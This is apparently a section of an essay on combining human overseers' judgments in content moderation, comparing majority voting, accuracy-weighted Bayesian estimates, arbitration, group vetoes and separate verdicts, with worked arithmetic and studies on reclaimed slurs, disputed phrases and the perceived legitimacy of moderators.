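Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated teams of 20 moderators using 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 comments, from the same toxicity collection that Fleisig and Gordon used. A randomly chosen team member decided whether to remove each comment. Chen and Lee then measured how much the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell, as rated by each group. With a team that matched the US population, it fell by 26.6% for Hispanic people. For Black people, it fell by at most 13.5% with any of four realistic teams, the smallest improvement for any racial group.

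Majority voting did not solve the problem. When a majority of five moderators decided, Black people benefited less than white people until they made up about 60% of the moderator pool, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people benefited less than others until they made up about 70%. These thresholds are rough because most people had rated only a few of the comments, and a model estimated their other votes. The comments also covered every kind of toxicity, so the gaps show that groups have different standards, not necessarily that moderators missed attacks on a particular group.

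### Weighting by knowledge

Suppose, as in the earlier routing example, that a generalist catches 40% of cases of a certain harm and a matched overseer catches 85%. Suppose also that 5% of all outputs are harmful, and that a generalist passes 95% of harmless outputs while a matched overseer passes 90%. Now three generalists judge an output harmless and one matched overseer judges it harmful.

Before anyone looks at the output, the odds of harm are 5 to 95. The matched overseer flags 85% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, so her "yes" multiplies the odds by 8.5. A generalist passes 60% of harmful outputs and 95% of harmless ones, so each "no" multiplies the odds by about 0.63. If the four make their mistakes independently, the odds are

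(0.05/0.95) × (0.85/0.10) × (0.60/0.95)³ ≈ 0.113

and the chance of harm is 0.113/1.113, or about 10%.

But the generalists may all have misread the same hand sign in the same way. If they share one blind spot, the second and third "no" add nothing to the first, and the odds are

(0.05/0.95) × (0.85/0.10) × (0.60/0.95) ≈ 0.283

which makes the chance of harm about 22%.

Whether to act depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a false alarm is a loss of 1, a missed harm is a loss of 10, and *p* is the chance of harm. Acting has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 10*p*. Acting is therefore better when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). Both estimates are above that, but a majority vote would have dismissed the case by three to one.

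The 10% estimate is barely high enough. A fourth independent generalist saying "no" would lower it to under 7%. But if the generalists share a blind spot, the estimate would stay at 22% even if a hundred more said "no". A company should therefore find out whether its overseers tend to make the same mistakes before it treats their agreement as reassuring.

The next table applies different rules to 10,000 outputs, 500 of them harmful, with the same four overseers making independent mistakes.

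| Rule for acting | Harms caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of the four flag it | 154 | 8 | About 3,460 |
| The matched overseer flags it | 425 | 950 | 1,700 |
| The weighted chance of harm is above 9% | 451 | 1,012 | About 1,500 |
| Anyone flags it | 484 | 2,170 | About 2,330 |

A majority vote catches fewer harms than the 200 that one generalist would catch alone. Weighting does best because a flag from either the matched overseer or at least two generalists is enough to trigger action, so the generalists can overrule her if she misses something.

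However, real companies seldom know these accuracies, and cases with known answers are scarce for the harms that few people recognise. If a company relied on group membership instead, it could favour the group's most advantaged members, a risk Táíwò warns about in deference.

### Arbitration on stated reasons

An arbitrator can compare the overseers' explanations, as in Google DeepMind's red-teaming exercise. This lets one well-informed person prevail over several others without the company having to measure anyone's accuracy. A note saying "the caption says he is reclaiming these words" might have kept the Instagram post from being removed.

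Meta could not tell the Oversight Board why three moderators had made the same mistake, because its moderators do not record their reasons. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked for another review. The Board points out that this is much less likely to happen with posts in languages other than English, or with posts by groups that have few members working at Meta.

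Arbitration favours people who argue well and can fail overseers who recognise a harm but struggle to explain it. The overseers should at least write down their reasons before they see anyone else's, since judges in the minority on panels of identical AI models gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

The user whose post is under review may know something that none of the overseers do. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, stresses the importance of letting users contest decisions. An appeal lets the arbitrator consider the user's reasons as well as the overseers'.

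### A veto for the affected group

With a veto, an output counts as harmful if the affected group's overseer says so, whatever the others think. This protects the group from being outvoted, but the company first has to identify the affected group and decide who speaks for it. In the example above, letting the matched overseer decide alone would catch 425 harms and raise 950 false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile if a false alarm leads to a second look, but not if it leads to an arrest.

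No study seems to have tested a veto reserved for the affected group. Chen and Lee tried removing a comment if any one of five moderators objected, whatever group that moderator belonged to, and Black, lesbian, gay and bisexual people were still the least protected. But many panels would have had nobody from the affected group. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool, 59% of randomly chosen five-person panels will include none of its members.

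A veto is also easy to abuse. The owner of the Instagram account said homophobic trolls reported its posts in large numbers. If anyone claiming to be gay could have a post removed, the trolls would claim to be gay. Even honest veto-holders can silence other members of their own group. A weaker veto would reduce both problems by holding an output back only until an arbitrator had read the objection.

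### Separate verdicts

A company doesn't always need a single verdict. It can record that the generalists saw no harm and the matched overseer did, or that disabled people in India and the United States judged a remark differently. A chatbot could also treat the same compliment differently depending on where its user lives, but someone would have to check that it wasn't relying on a stereotype of the user's country.

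Some websites let each user choose what to filter out. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a participant in an earlier study who objected that a switch for hiding the n-word would be a particular problem for African Americans who use it in a reclaimed sense. Such settings also make users responsible for protecting themselves.

Keeping overseers' verdicts separate doesn't help when a single decision has to be made. For example, someone has to decide whether an outreach worker should visit the writer of a threatening post.

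### Knowing and deciding

The calculation above combines two kinds of judgment. The chance of harm, whether 10% or 22%, depends on what a post means and what is likely to follow, so people who know the harm should have the most influence on that estimate. Treating a missed harm as ten times as bad as a false alarm is a value judgment. If it were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%, and the company should act only if the generalists shared a blind spot.

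Being able to read a hand sign doesn't give someone sole authority to weigh that harm. In Chicago, people who might be shot and young men whom the police might wrongly arrest both have a claim to be heard.

People seem to distinguish between recognising that a comment is harmful and wanting it removed. Chen and Lee found that women wanted to remove more comments than men did, and Asian people more than white people, although neither women nor Asian people rated the comments as more toxic. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, asked 863 registered users of a news publisher's comment system to judge real comments in categories such as hate speech and threats of violence. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Some denied that a comment was toxic, while others appealed to free speech or thought the comment was not bad enough to remove.

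A company could therefore ask matched overseers what an output means and whom it could hurt, then let a broader group decide what to do about outputs of that kind. The broader group should include people who suffer from each mistake. It could leave a harmful post up, but it should not change the record to say the post was harmless.

### When two affected groups disagree

"From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. Some people hear the phrase as a call to destroy Israel and its people, while others use it to call for Palestinian equality and self-determination. In 2024 the Oversight Board considered three posts containing it. The Board explains in *New Decision Highlights Why Standalone Use of “From the River to the Sea” Should Not Lead to Content Removal* that the majority let the posts stay up because they expressed solidarity with Palestinians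 and did not call for violence. The Israeli news site Calcalist reports that a minority would have allowed the phrase only in posts with an explicit disclaimer.

Giving more weight to those who know more does not settle this dispute, because members of both groups can know things about the phrase that outsiders miss. Vetoes do not settle it either, because if one group could veto keeping a post and the other could veto removing it, neither action would be possible. The majority's approach of looking at each post resolves the factual question of whether the writer was threatening anyone, but leaves open how much weight to give the fear of a reader who cannot tell what the writer meant.

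Inserra (2024), a former member of Meta's policy staff, argued in a public comment to the Board that no rule applied to millions of posts could satisfy both sides. Restricting the phrase silences political speech, while allowing it lets people with violent intentions claim they meant it the other way. He also warned that treating one meaning as the correct one invites bias. This seems right, and it gives the people who make the rule a reason to say openly which mistake they have chosen to risk.

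### When a group's own words look like abuse

Reclaimed slurs tend to cause false alarms. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed. In one, a Greek drag queen used a slur for gay men to describe her own walk. Another told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose name includes a word that people have used to insult Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste system. Meta restored all five after the Board took up the appeals. The Board chose these cases, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

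The earlier arithmetic also applies when three generalists flag a post and one matched overseer passes it. If the generalists' mistakes are independent, the chance of harm is about 82%. If all three reacted to the same word, their flags count as one vote and the chance is under 7%, which is too low to justify removal.

This assumes the matched overseer is reliable, but the insiders in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* seldom agreed about reclaimed words. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) reports much more agreement about slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. Its raters gave the same harm score to 83% of posts when they assumed the writer belonged to the group, and to 69.5% when they assumed the writer did not. The researchers dropped 88 cases of extreme disagreement, which may have raised these figures.

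*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* quotes a trans person who did not use a reclaimed slur for gay men because it seemed to belong mainly to gay men who are not trans. The person also wondered whether removing a post to protect someone it hurt would harm the people who use the word. The Board heard a similar concern about the Arabic words, which some people may still hear as slurs whatever the speaker intends.

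In the study by Dorn and colleagues, posts by members of the targeted group seemed harmful mainly when the writer used the slur against someone else. A company could therefore leave up posts in which people clearly use a slur for themselves and send those aimed at another person to a matched overseer. Some readers would still be hurt by the posts left up, but removing them would stop people from describing themselves in their own words, which seems worse since readers can move on.

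### When reported hurt does not settle the question

If someone says an output hurt them, that is good evidence that it did, but it doesn't follow that the developer should prevent it. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied photo searches that return the wrong pictures, such as a search for ovens that returns a picture of a woman without an oven. They distinguish experiential harm, where people report feeling bad, from pragmatic harm, a measurable change in how people think about or treat a group.

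In an experiment with 600 people, seeing stereotypical errors caused no clear change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A single exposure may be too little to change them. In another experiment, 100 people rated from 0 to 9 how harmful they personally found various errors. Women rated stereotypical errors about one point higher than neutral ones, while men rated the two kinds about the same.

A third experiment, with 300 people, compared errors that fit a stereotype, such as wrongly finding a skirt in a picture of a woman, with errors that broke one, such as wrongly finding a skirt in a picture of a man. Women were more upset by the errors that fit a stereotype, and men by the errors that broke one. Reducing one kind of error could increase the other, so a developer may have to decide whose distress matters more.

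Wang and colleagues suggest that the men's reactions may come from anxiety about masculinity or from prejudice against trans people, and that developers should give such reactions less weight. They draw on standpoint epistemology to argue that developers need to understand why people are hurt as well as how much.

It is reasonable to respond differently to different kinds of distress, but the experiment did not measure why the men were upset. Mislabelled clothing and cosmetics pushed women's ratings in the same direction as men's, though less strongly, so a rule that discounted only men's reports would treat similar reactions differently. Asking people for their reasons would be better. A man who thinks no man should wear lipstick has a weaker claim than one who has been bullied for seeming effeminate and feels mocked by the software.

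### Which decision-makers people accept

Even a good decision may cause trouble if people don't accept that the decision-maker had the right to make it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about disputed posts. They randomly varied whether the post had stayed up and whether the decision supposedly came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the decision-maker, and their answers were combined into a score with a 20-point range.

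Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best, and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. The panels' one-point lead over contractors could have been due to chance. Whether participants agreed with the decision made a much larger difference, up to about 7.4 points.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, decision-makers who judged whether online content was harmfully misleading. They removed the effect of agreement by telling participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision.

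| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Thirty people representative of the country, who passed a knowledge test and discussed the case | 4.21 |
| Three people representative of the country, with no test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Three users of the website, with no test or discussion | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Letting the experts discuss the case raised their score to 4.33. Enlarging a jury from 30 to 3,000 people made no further difference. Republicans rated the best juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse, so no single choice would satisfy everyone.

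The process may matter less elsewhere. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* describes an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Agreement with the outcome again had the most consistent effect, while it made little difference whether an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organisation made the decision. When people disliked an algorithm's decision, being able to contest it did not make them more willing to accept it, and ratings dropped significantly.

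The two American studies used experts such as lawyers, journalists and health professionals, and none of the juries came from an affected group. The studies therefore don't show whether the public would accept a decision by two Chicago outreach workers. The results for tested juries are somewhat encouraging, because they suggest that ordinary people gain legitimacy when they have shown they know the subject.
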